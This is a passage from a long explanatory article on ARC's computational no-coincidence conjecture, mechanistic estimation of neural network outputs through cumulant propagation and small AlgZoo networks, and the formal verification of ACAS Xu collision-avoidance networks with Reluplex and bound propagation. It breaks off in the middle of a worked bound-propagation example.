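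Fink's measure of simplicity is narrow. It treats the function that copies one of two inputs as equally complex as the function that is true when exactly one input is true, because both have two 1s in their truth tables. Random layers also produce the two functions equally often. The effect needs many layers, since constant functions start to dominate only at around 2ᵏ layers for k inputs, or about 256 layers for eight inputs. With 300 inputs, the typical truth table would still be almost exactly half 1s after a million layers. Fink suggests that a similar bias may explain why machine learning tends to find simple solutions, but the calculation covers functions drawn at random, not functions selected by training.

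## Random reversible circuits: does every surprising property have a short explanation?

The estimate that Antihydra almost certainly never halts treats a fixed sequence of numbers as if coin tosses had produced it. Mathematicians reason this way about many statements they can't prove. For example, they believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. Nobody is close to proving this. Nobody has even ruled out that every digit of π from some point on is a 0 or a 1.

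The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), traces this confidence to a "no-coincidence principle", the idea that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If π contained only finitely many 7s, for example, there would have to be an explanation. Almost every explanation Gowers can imagine for a bias in the digits would make it show up within the first million, and people have computed trillions of digits without finding a bias.

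Some apparent coincidences have reasons. The number e^(π√163) begins 262537412640768743.99999999999925, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Number theory explains this by showing that the number is the sum of 640320³, 744 and a series of extremely small terms. A reason doesn't have to be a proof. Gowers applies the principle only to reasonably natural statements.

No one can prove or refute the principle as it stands, because words like "outrageous", "reason" and "natural" are too vague. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks, proposes a precise version for logic circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

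### A circuit that never takes zeros to zeros

A gate is reversible if its outputs determine its inputs. A reversible gate with three inputs and three outputs rearranges the eight possible combinations of three bits, so there are 8! = 40,320 such gates. A circuit made of reversible gates never gives the same output for two different inputs.

Take a reversible circuit C with 3n wires. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit and an "advice string" of bits, such that:

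- for every circuit with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

ARC's example of a random circuit has n² layers of n random gates each, with wires assigned to gates at random in every layer. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires and 1,000 gates.

P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation of the 2³ⁿ possible inputs. Of these inputs, 2²ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

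(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking P, so on average 1,024 of them do. The chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that consists of a NOT gate on every wire flips every bit, so every input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. The conjecture implies that every other circuit with P also has some feature that V can detect with the help of a short advice string.

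At n = 10, some circuits should have P by luck, because there are more than 10⁴⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose the 1,000 gates. V can handle these circuits by trying all the relevant inputs, whose number is only about the square of the number of gates. As n grows, luck soon becomes an implausible explanation. With ARC's suggested layout, the expected number of circuits that have P by luck is already below 10^(−500) at n = 16. In general, luck matters only for circuits with roughly 2ⁿ/n gates or more, and for circuits that large, trying every relevant input takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit.

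### How rare the property is

These estimates assume that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations, which mathematicians have only partly proved. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that when gates act on neighbouring wires, the outputs for any k inputs are nearly independent once the depth reaches roughly the number of wires times k².

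Near-independence of pairs is enough to show that P is rare. The number of inputs that violate P then has a mean and a variance of about 2ⁿ, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that no input violates P is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10 this bound is about one in a thousand, which is low enough for the 99 per cent condition to make sense but far above 10^(−445).

Gowers also conjectured that no efficient test can tell a deep random reversible circuit from a random permutation. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, October 2026) described the conjecture as still wide open. A related conjecture from 2004, that near-independence of every four outputs would be enough for circuits built from simple local steps to pass all efficient tests, is false. Even a proof of Gowers's conjecture would not confirm the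 figure of e^(−2ⁿ), because no efficient test for property P is known.

### Two earlier versions that failed

ARC first considered ordinary circuits with n inputs and one output, and the property that the output is always 1. But most deep circuits with random layers compute constant functions, as in Fink's calculation, so this property is often not a coincidence.

Sampling the circuits in some other way would not have fixed this version, because V could succeed without any advice. It could run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if every output was 1. This test accepts every circuit whose output is always 1. If a typical circuit outputs 0 half the time, the test accepts only about one typical circuit in a million.

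The next version used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property that the outputs are never all zero. A random function gives all zeros for about one input in 2ⁿ. For n = 100, finding an example would take around 10³⁰ tries, so sampling no longer works. But the problem with constant functions remained. Reversible gates avoid it because they never merge two inputs, however many layers the circuit has. ARC accepts that someone may find a trick that makes the current version trivial too, and would then revise it.

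### Why the verifier may make mistakes

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. To show this, take any logic circuit C with n inputs and one output, and build a reversible circuit C′ that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. C′ leaves x and y unchanged. It leaves z unchanged if C(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. Running C′ twice restores the original input, so it is reversible.

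An input to C′ ends in n zeros exactly when z is all zeros. For such an input, if C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. C′ therefore has P exactly when no x makes C output 1, that is, when C is unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here by mistake.) An efficient method for deciding P would therefore decide whether any given circuit is unsatisfiable, which is as hard as any problem in coNP.

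If V never accepted a circuit without P, an advice string would be a short certificate that a circuit has P and, through C′, that a formula is unsatisfiable. NP would then equal coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, don't believe. They therefore require V to reject only 99 per cent of random circuits.

This makes V's task much easier. Circuits like C′ have a conspicuous structure that random circuits almost never have, so V can accept all of them without working out which ones have P.

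V probably has to accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking P, so about 37 per cent (1/e) of these circuits have P by chance. If no short explanation distinguishes them from the other 63 per cent, V has to accept both groups. ARC therefore compares the advice string to a heuristic argument, which gives a reason why P might well hold, rather than to a proof.

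The link with NP and coNP also makes the conjecture hard to refute. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier that made no mistakes would exist, and the conjecture would be true because the property P is rare. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP as complexity classes.

### Reducing the error rate

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues, under an extra assumption, that if V can reject 99 per cent of the circuits that lack P, then for any percentage below 100, some other verifier can reject at least that percentage of them.

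A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but some advice string makes V accept it. That advice string and an input that breaks P form a short certificate, so recognising false positives is in NP. Recognising circuits without P is NP-complete. Some efficient translation therefore turns every false positive into a circuit without P, and every other circuit into one with P.

The new verifier accepts a circuit only if V accepts both the circuit and its translation, each with its own advice string. A circuit with P still passes, because its translation also has P. A circuit without P passes only if V wrongly accepts both it and its translation.

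The extra assumption is that one can always choose the translation so that at least a fixed share δ of the false positives fail this second test. After m rounds, the error rate is at most (1 − δ)^m per cent. If δ is 10 per cent, 88 rounds bring it below one in a million.

However, if each translation squares the size of the circuit, ten rounds multiply the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time by 1,024. The running time stays polynomial for any fixed error rate, but the error rate never reaches zero, so the argument doesn't show that NP = coNP.

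The assumption may also be wrong. Standard translations produce highly structured circuits such as C′. If V accepts all of those, the second test removes no false positives. The post calls the assumption reasonable, but its author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, finds the amplified conjecture plausible and says that deriving it without the assumption would not make the original much less credible.

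### Neural networks with random weights

ARC chose reversible circuits because they are simple to analyse, but it aims to explain neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks with random weights behave like random functions. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below and applies an activation function to it. In very wide, deep networks with random weights, the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution.

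The average matters because it affects the correlation between the signals that two different inputs produce. If the correlation is 0 in one layer, it is a²/s in the next, where a is the average of the activation function and s is the average of its square. For ReLU, the common activation function max(0, z), a² is 1/(2π) and s is ½, so the correlation rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. It rises to 0.49 and 0.60 in the next two layers and tends to 1, so a deep ReLU network with random weights responds to all inputs in nearly the same way.

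Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from ReLU makes its average zero. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over three layers and tends to 0. Tanh already has an average of zero, and correlations in tanh networks also tend to 0.

The proof uses an approximation for wide networks and establishes a weaker form of independence than the results for reversible circuits. The remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially as the network grows, not exponentially.

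Dunbar and Aaronson also propose a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, but take no view on whether it is true. It concerns networks with the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. This property isn't rare enough. Each input makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so on average one input does so. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property by chance, and no verifier can accept all of those while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. One repair would be to use only half of the outputs, which would reduce the chance to about e^(−2^(n/2)).

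### What an answer would mean for trained networks

A trained network such as GPT-4 predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights. ARC thinks this surprising property must have an explanation in the network's structure, though not necessarily one that people could understand. Dunbar and Aaronson would take a proof of the conjecture, together with an accurate verifier, as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson would expect AI models to contain them. ARC says a refutation might lead it to change its research direction.

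The comparison between P and good prediction is loose. Anyone can measure a network's average error by sampling, as with the circuits that always output 1. P is more like a safety property, because a single bad input among a huge number violates it.

There is little direct evidence either way. ARC's researchers generated small circuits with P at random and found that the reason each one had P was obvious, but this may not be true of large circuits. *refuting NCP*, a sceptic's working note, predicts that the principle will hold for many "squishy", roughly compressible systems but not in general.

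The conjecture could also be true without providing the explanations ARC wants. V has to separate circuits with P from most random circuits, but its test does not have to depend on why they have P. V might accept a circuit just because the circuit contains an unusual number of NOT gates. ARC acknowledges this, and thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

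A good explanation may exist but be hard to find. The conjecture concerns only whether an advice string exists, and searching for one could take exponential time. Someone who built a circuit to have P and then disguised it could supply the advice from memory, but someone given only the finished circuit might never find it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, treats existence and discovery as separate bets. The first is that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, and Christiano puts the odds of that at less than 50-50.

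If the conjecture is true, ARC expects that it can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out infinitely many circuits having P by luck, since V could store a finite list of exceptions. As with Antihydra, showing that this is very unlikely wouldn't prove that it never happens. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that they had good reason to trust.

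By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a proof, refutation or revised version of the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center has since focused on the related question of whether estimates deduced from a network's weights can match the accuracy of sampling.

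## Estimating what a neural network does from its weights

Calculating a neural network's exact average output over all the inputs it might receive is usually impractical. The standard method, sampling, is to run the network on random inputs and average the outputs. If the output has a standard deviation of 1, the average of N runs has a typical error of 1/√N. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² runs, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs.

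Each layer of a network n units wide takes n² multiplications per run, so for a fixed number of layers, the number of multiplications needed to reach an error of ε by sampling grows as n²/ε². A network with four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 units needs about 330,000 multiplications per run. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes a million runs, or about 3.3 × 10¹¹ multiplications.

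Rare events are harder still to estimate by sampling, because an event with a probability far below 1/N will probably not occur in N runs. Knowing the system's structure can help a great deal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that flags an output only when three independent conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. The detector flags one input in 10¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a case. Someone who knows about the conditions can instead estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹².

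### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate is deduced from a system's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network with n on-off inputs outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 observed 1s and keeps the predicted average of 0 for all other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, in line with its no-coincidence conjecture. Given that explanation, a mechanistic estimator may return 1.

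ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Every type of network should have an estimator that matches the squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation, given an explanation about as long as the network's list of weights. The explanation is data for an algorithm, like the advice string in the no-coincidence conjecture, and need not make sense to people.

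One of ARC's examples shows why this might be true. A logic circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 in 49 per cent of cases, but a rough argument gives an estimate of 50 per cent. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 random runs. If only the first ten inputs affect the output, an estimator given that explanation can ignore the other 90. It can then get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 combinations of the first ten, which is about a tenth of the work.

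The first version of ARC's principle had a loophole. It required only one number per network, so the explanation could simply contain that number. The revised version divides the input into two parts, c and x, and requires the average over x for a randomly chosen c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the network.

Even the revised version guarantees only that a good explanation exists, so ARC also proposes a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm follows the training process, receives the same random choices and builds the explanation as the weights change. This algorithm must take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took exactly as long as training, the total time would be double that of training alone.

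An algorithm that followed a network's training could record each piece of structure as it formed, even if the finished weights hid that structure. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that its text reveals nothing, to anyone with feasible computing power, beyond its output for each input. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, points out that if a network's weights hid its workings in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

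### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for networks is cumulant propagation. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for the values in each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

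An example network has two inputs, each drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Unit A has weights 0.6 and 0.8, so its weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. ReLU then replaces negative values with 0. The average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the average squared output is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. Sampling would need about 341,000 runs to estimate the average output to within 0.001.

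Unit B has weights 1 and 0. Its output has the same mean and variance as A's, and the covariance between the two weighted sums is 0.6. To find the covariance after ReLU, the method uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a sum of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs. The covariance of the two outputs is then

0.6/4 + 0.6²/(4π) + 0.6⁴/(48π) + … ≈ 0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 = 0.180.

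Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts B's output from A's and applies ReLU to the difference. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322. If it were Gaussian, the new unit's average output would be 0.399 × √0.322, or 0.227. The true average is 0.178. The Gaussian assumption fails because A and B both output 0 for 35 per cent of inputs, which makes the difference exactly 0. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.206, which is still too high.

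Wide networks with random weights are easier to estimate. Each unit adds up hundreds of weakly related values, so its sum is much closer to Gaussian and needs only small corrections. The difficulty is the number of cumulants. With 256 units, there are 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are duplicates. Users therefore choose a maximum order K and ignore higher-order cumulants.

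### Random networks: what the method gains

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem on how much accuracy this loses. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit takes every value in the layer below as input. For random weights and a fixed number of layers, the squared error of the paper's algorithm falls as 1/nᴷ. The algorithm stores the cumulants in a compressed form, which lets it reach an error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions and errors of at most about 1/n.

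The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so terms that involve high powers of it soon become negligible. A unit's variance doesn't shrink in this way, so the algorithm has to separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues left out these adjustments, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tested its method on ReLU networks 256 units wide, using about 17 billion sample runs to establish the true averages. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than chance would, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor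 of ten at most.

The algorithm's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues took 205 random networks and estimated how often a unit's weighted sum exceeded 3. They let the algorithm use about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with N runs has a relative error of about 1/√(pN) for an event of probability p. When p is below 1/N, this error exceeds 100 per cent, so a guess of zero would be more accurate. The algorithm's relative error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times rarer than 1/N. A sampler would have a 1 per cent chance of seeing such an event at least once in 5,695 runs.

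These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithm often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time, because the existing code spends most of its time on steps that account for little of the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to solve this.

### The effect of depth

Depth is a more basic limit. The compressed algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers and fourth-order cumulants, it did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, so the bound depends on the network's depth relative to its width.

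In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest that tested this. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, so L/n was 1/8. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledges that variants of sampling tended to do best. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, cites a measurement in which third-order cumulants improved accuracy 46-fold at a depth of 4 but only 1.3-fold at a depth of 32.

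For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, partly to give cumulant methods a better chance. Their ratio of depth to width, L/n, is 1/64, the same as for the four-layer networks in the May paper. Cumulant methods did much better. *Everything we tried*, by a solo entrant called 504aldo, describes an entry that used third-order cumulants and scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used.

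The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo, whose code the AI model Claude wrote, had to find a way to carry the third-order cumulants with less computation. Approximating part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances, with one extra number per layer, roughly halved the error. 504aldo fitted those numbers to eight example networks, so the entry wasn't purely deductive. A few entrants scored even better in September, and 504aldo couldn't work out how.

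### Why training breaks the approximation

These results all concern random weights, which almost never line up in a way that makes a particular high-order cumulant important, so the algorithm can ignore those cumulants. But training selects weights for useful behaviour, which may depend on such an alignment.

Suppose that training makes 20 units each output 1 or −1 with equal chance, but always with an even number of −1s. Any 19 of the units still behave like independent coin tosses, so all the means and covariances are the same as for 20 independent units. But the product of all 20 outputs is always 1, whereas for independent units it would average 0. If a later part of the network computes this product, an estimator that tracks cumulants only up to third or fourth order will estimate its average as 0 instead of 1. Tracking all cumulants up to order 20 is impossible, since a layer of 256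 units has 256²⁰ combinations of that order.

An explanation could help by identifying the few high-order cumulants that matter to the estimator. ARC hopes to update such an explanation after each step of training, and compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution, so that the estimator could treat the remaining detail as random. Nobody has yet turned this into a method that works for trained networks in general.

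In 2025 ARC reported progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Cumulant propagation isn't enough even for these networks, because the largest cumulants may be of high order. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's earlier experiments with small trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models), describes methods that use a network's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs. These methods did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which tries more of the inputs that seem likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for having done so.

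Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network 8 units wide to imitate a random one 16 units wide. They estimated the average error from the weights of both networks, rather than measuring it on sample inputs, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce it. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

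If the matching sampling principle holds for trained networks, deduction could be more efficient than playing games for estimating, for example, how often one chess-playing network beats another. Chess has fixed rules, but most uses of a network also depend on facts about the world. One cannot work out how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework by analysing its weights, as ARC's Winer notes, so an estimator has to learn such facts from data.

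The estimator also needs a definition of the event whose probability it estimates. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that nothing inside a model determines which outcomes serve people's purposes, since that depends on the people and the situation. This is the problem of writing a specification, and better estimates wouldn't solve it. Christiano suggested estimating the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, but conceded that this would miss harm investigators couldn't detect.

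### AlgZoo: 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Very small networks help show how hard trained networks are to analyse. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has focused most on those that read a list of numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second largest. These networks keep a few values in memory and update them with the same weights at every step.

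The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x and y, so the second largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. After reading x, its two memory units hold max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the difference between them is x. After reading y, they hold max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y). The first is positive only when x is smaller, and the second only when y is smaller.

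The trained network works in much the same way, but in some cases it multiplies x and y by slightly different amounts. The amounts differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network makes a mistake on about one pair in 13,000, where the two numbers are nearly equal. ARC deduced this error rate from the weights in a few operations. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

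ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, of whether it fully understands a network. The test measures, in bits, how much luck the network's performance would still seem to involve given the explanation. Each yes-or-no fact about the weights that the explanation relies on adds one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2ᵏ adds k bits. Any remaining gap between the estimate and the actual performance adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

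For the 10-parameter network, 14 bits cover the signs of the weights and the sizes of some of them, and 4 bits cover comparisons between coefficients. Two near-equalities, each to within one part in 2¹¹, account for another 22 bits, bringing the total to about 40. ARC informally judges it plausible that training applied about that much optimisation.

The accounting is meant to stop a list of cases from passing as an explanation. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so in principle one can work through every linear piece, which is essentially what ARC did for the 10-parameter network. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and checking them all would soon take more bits than the weights contain. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the list for a 32-parameter network that finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC's estimate is roughly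 as efficient as sampling, and its researchers think they more or less understand the network.

ARC has not managed to estimate from the weights what a network with 432 parameters does. The network has 16 memory units, reads ten numbers and correctly identifies the second largest 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of the units do. One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others compute similar maximums with a different number left out. When the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. A hand-built network based on this idea is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 units. The trained network must therefore do something different with its 16, and most of the other 11 are too densely connected to analyse in the same way.

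As a result, ARC can't estimate the 95.3 per cent accuracy from the weights as efficiently as sampling can. Sampling is hard to beat here because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A laptop can do 10,000 runs, or about 29 million multiplications, in well under a second, and these give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Another commenter on *Returning to ARC* says they calculated this network's accuracy from its weights by adding up the mistakes it makes when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together. The code is private. They report that the result, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy exactly, which is odd because a sampled figure has random error. A calculation that only sorted the sampled mistakes by type would also match exactly, but it would not deduce anything from the weights.

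Christiano said in August 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC. Winer had written in June that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator must use structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which include efficiently explaining trained networks, before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

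## The aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu: proving properties of a trained network

Researchers have been proving properties of trained networks with about 13,000 parameters since 2017, although ARC could not work out from the weights how often a network with only 432 parameters is right. These researchers check whether any permitted input makes the network break a stated rule, which is a narrower question than ARC's.

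The best-known examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table that gives advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early prototype made up of 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

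Each network covers one combination of the system's previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50, and it outputs five scores, for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

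One safety property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As inequalities, the situation is:

- distance to the intruder: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet;
- direction of the intruder, measured from straight ahead: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees either way);
- heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own: ψ ≥ 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite);
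- speeds: at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

The network breaks the rule if the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores, which adds four more inequalities. A verifier searches for an input that satisfies the whole list. If there is none, the property holds. Testing can't establish this, even on the scale of earlier certification work, which ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters.

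### Up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns

A ReLU unit is on if its weighted sum z is positive, and off otherwise. When it is on, it outputs z unchanged. Once we fix which of the 300 units are on, every output is a linear function of the five inputs. The search for a violation then becomes a linear program, a list of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The list must include, for each unit, an inequality that keeps it on or off as assumed.

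A verifier could therefore solve one linear program for each on-off pattern. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, the same as the number of possible settings of the alarm circuit's 300 inputs.

Most of these patterns can't occur, because five inputs can't switch 300 units independently. Each unit in the first layer switches at a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries divide the space into at most 2,369,936 regions. Each later layer can split each existing region into at most that many pieces. Six layers therefore allow at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to check one by one.

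### Building a logical clause from ReLU units

Katz and colleagues also gave a proof that finding a violation is NP-complete. It translates any 3-SAT formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. NOT x becomes 1 − x, and the clause (x OR y OR z) becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z).

If all three variables are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the clause is 0. If at least one variable is 1, the unit outputs 0 and the clause is 1. Similarly, (NOT x OR NOT y OR z) becomes 1 − max(0, x + y − z − 1), which is 0 only when x and y are 1 and z is 0. The network's output is the sum of its clauses. With two clauses, the output can reach 2 exactly when some setting of the variables makes both true. A fast method for deciding which outputs a network can reach would therefore also decide satisfiability.

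This assumes that every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. If every input is ½, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause has the value 1, even in an unsatisfiable formula. The proof included extra ReLU units to exclude such inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that those units don't exclude them, and replaced them with the condition

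max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½,

which holds only when x is 0 or 1.

They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that every violation has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself as the certificate, but did not rule out that it might need a huge number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-off pattern, which takes one bit per unit, and a linear program can then check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-hard. Both results hold even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

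### How Reluplex avoided most of the cases

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex, a program written by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs. It treats a unit's weighted sum z and its output as separate variables, and at first allows them to violate the rule output = max(0, z). It then repairs the violations one at a time. The program splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after the same unit has needed five repairs.

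Reluplex also tracks the smallest and largest values each variable can take. If these bounds show that a unit's weighted sum must be positive, the unit is on and needs no split. After Reluplex had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applies. This took just under eight hours in total (28,156 seconds) and 52,080 splits (about 1,240 per network). Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took more than four and a half days, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Two general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3, could not answer any of eight simpler test questions within four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

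Two of the ten properties were false. One was that the network for encounters with a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left" would either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The lookup table disagreed with the network there, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The other was that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. This property failed for 35 of 36 networks, but the mistake was in the specification. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

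### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best current tools start by calculating bounds and split only when the bounds are too loose. For example, suppose a network has two ReLU units and one input x between −1 and 1. Unit A outputs max(0, x), unit B outputs max(0, x − ½), and the network's output is y = A − 2B. The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = ½.

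Interval arithmetic gives ranges of 0 to 1 for A and 0 to ½ for B, so y is at most 1. This bound is too high to prove the property because it combines the largest value of A, which occurs only at x = 1, with the smallest value of B, which occurs only when x is at most ½.

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this loss by using straight lines in x as bounds. Over the whole range, A is at most (x + 1)/2 and B is at least ¼(x − ½), so

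y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ½(x − ½) = 0.75.

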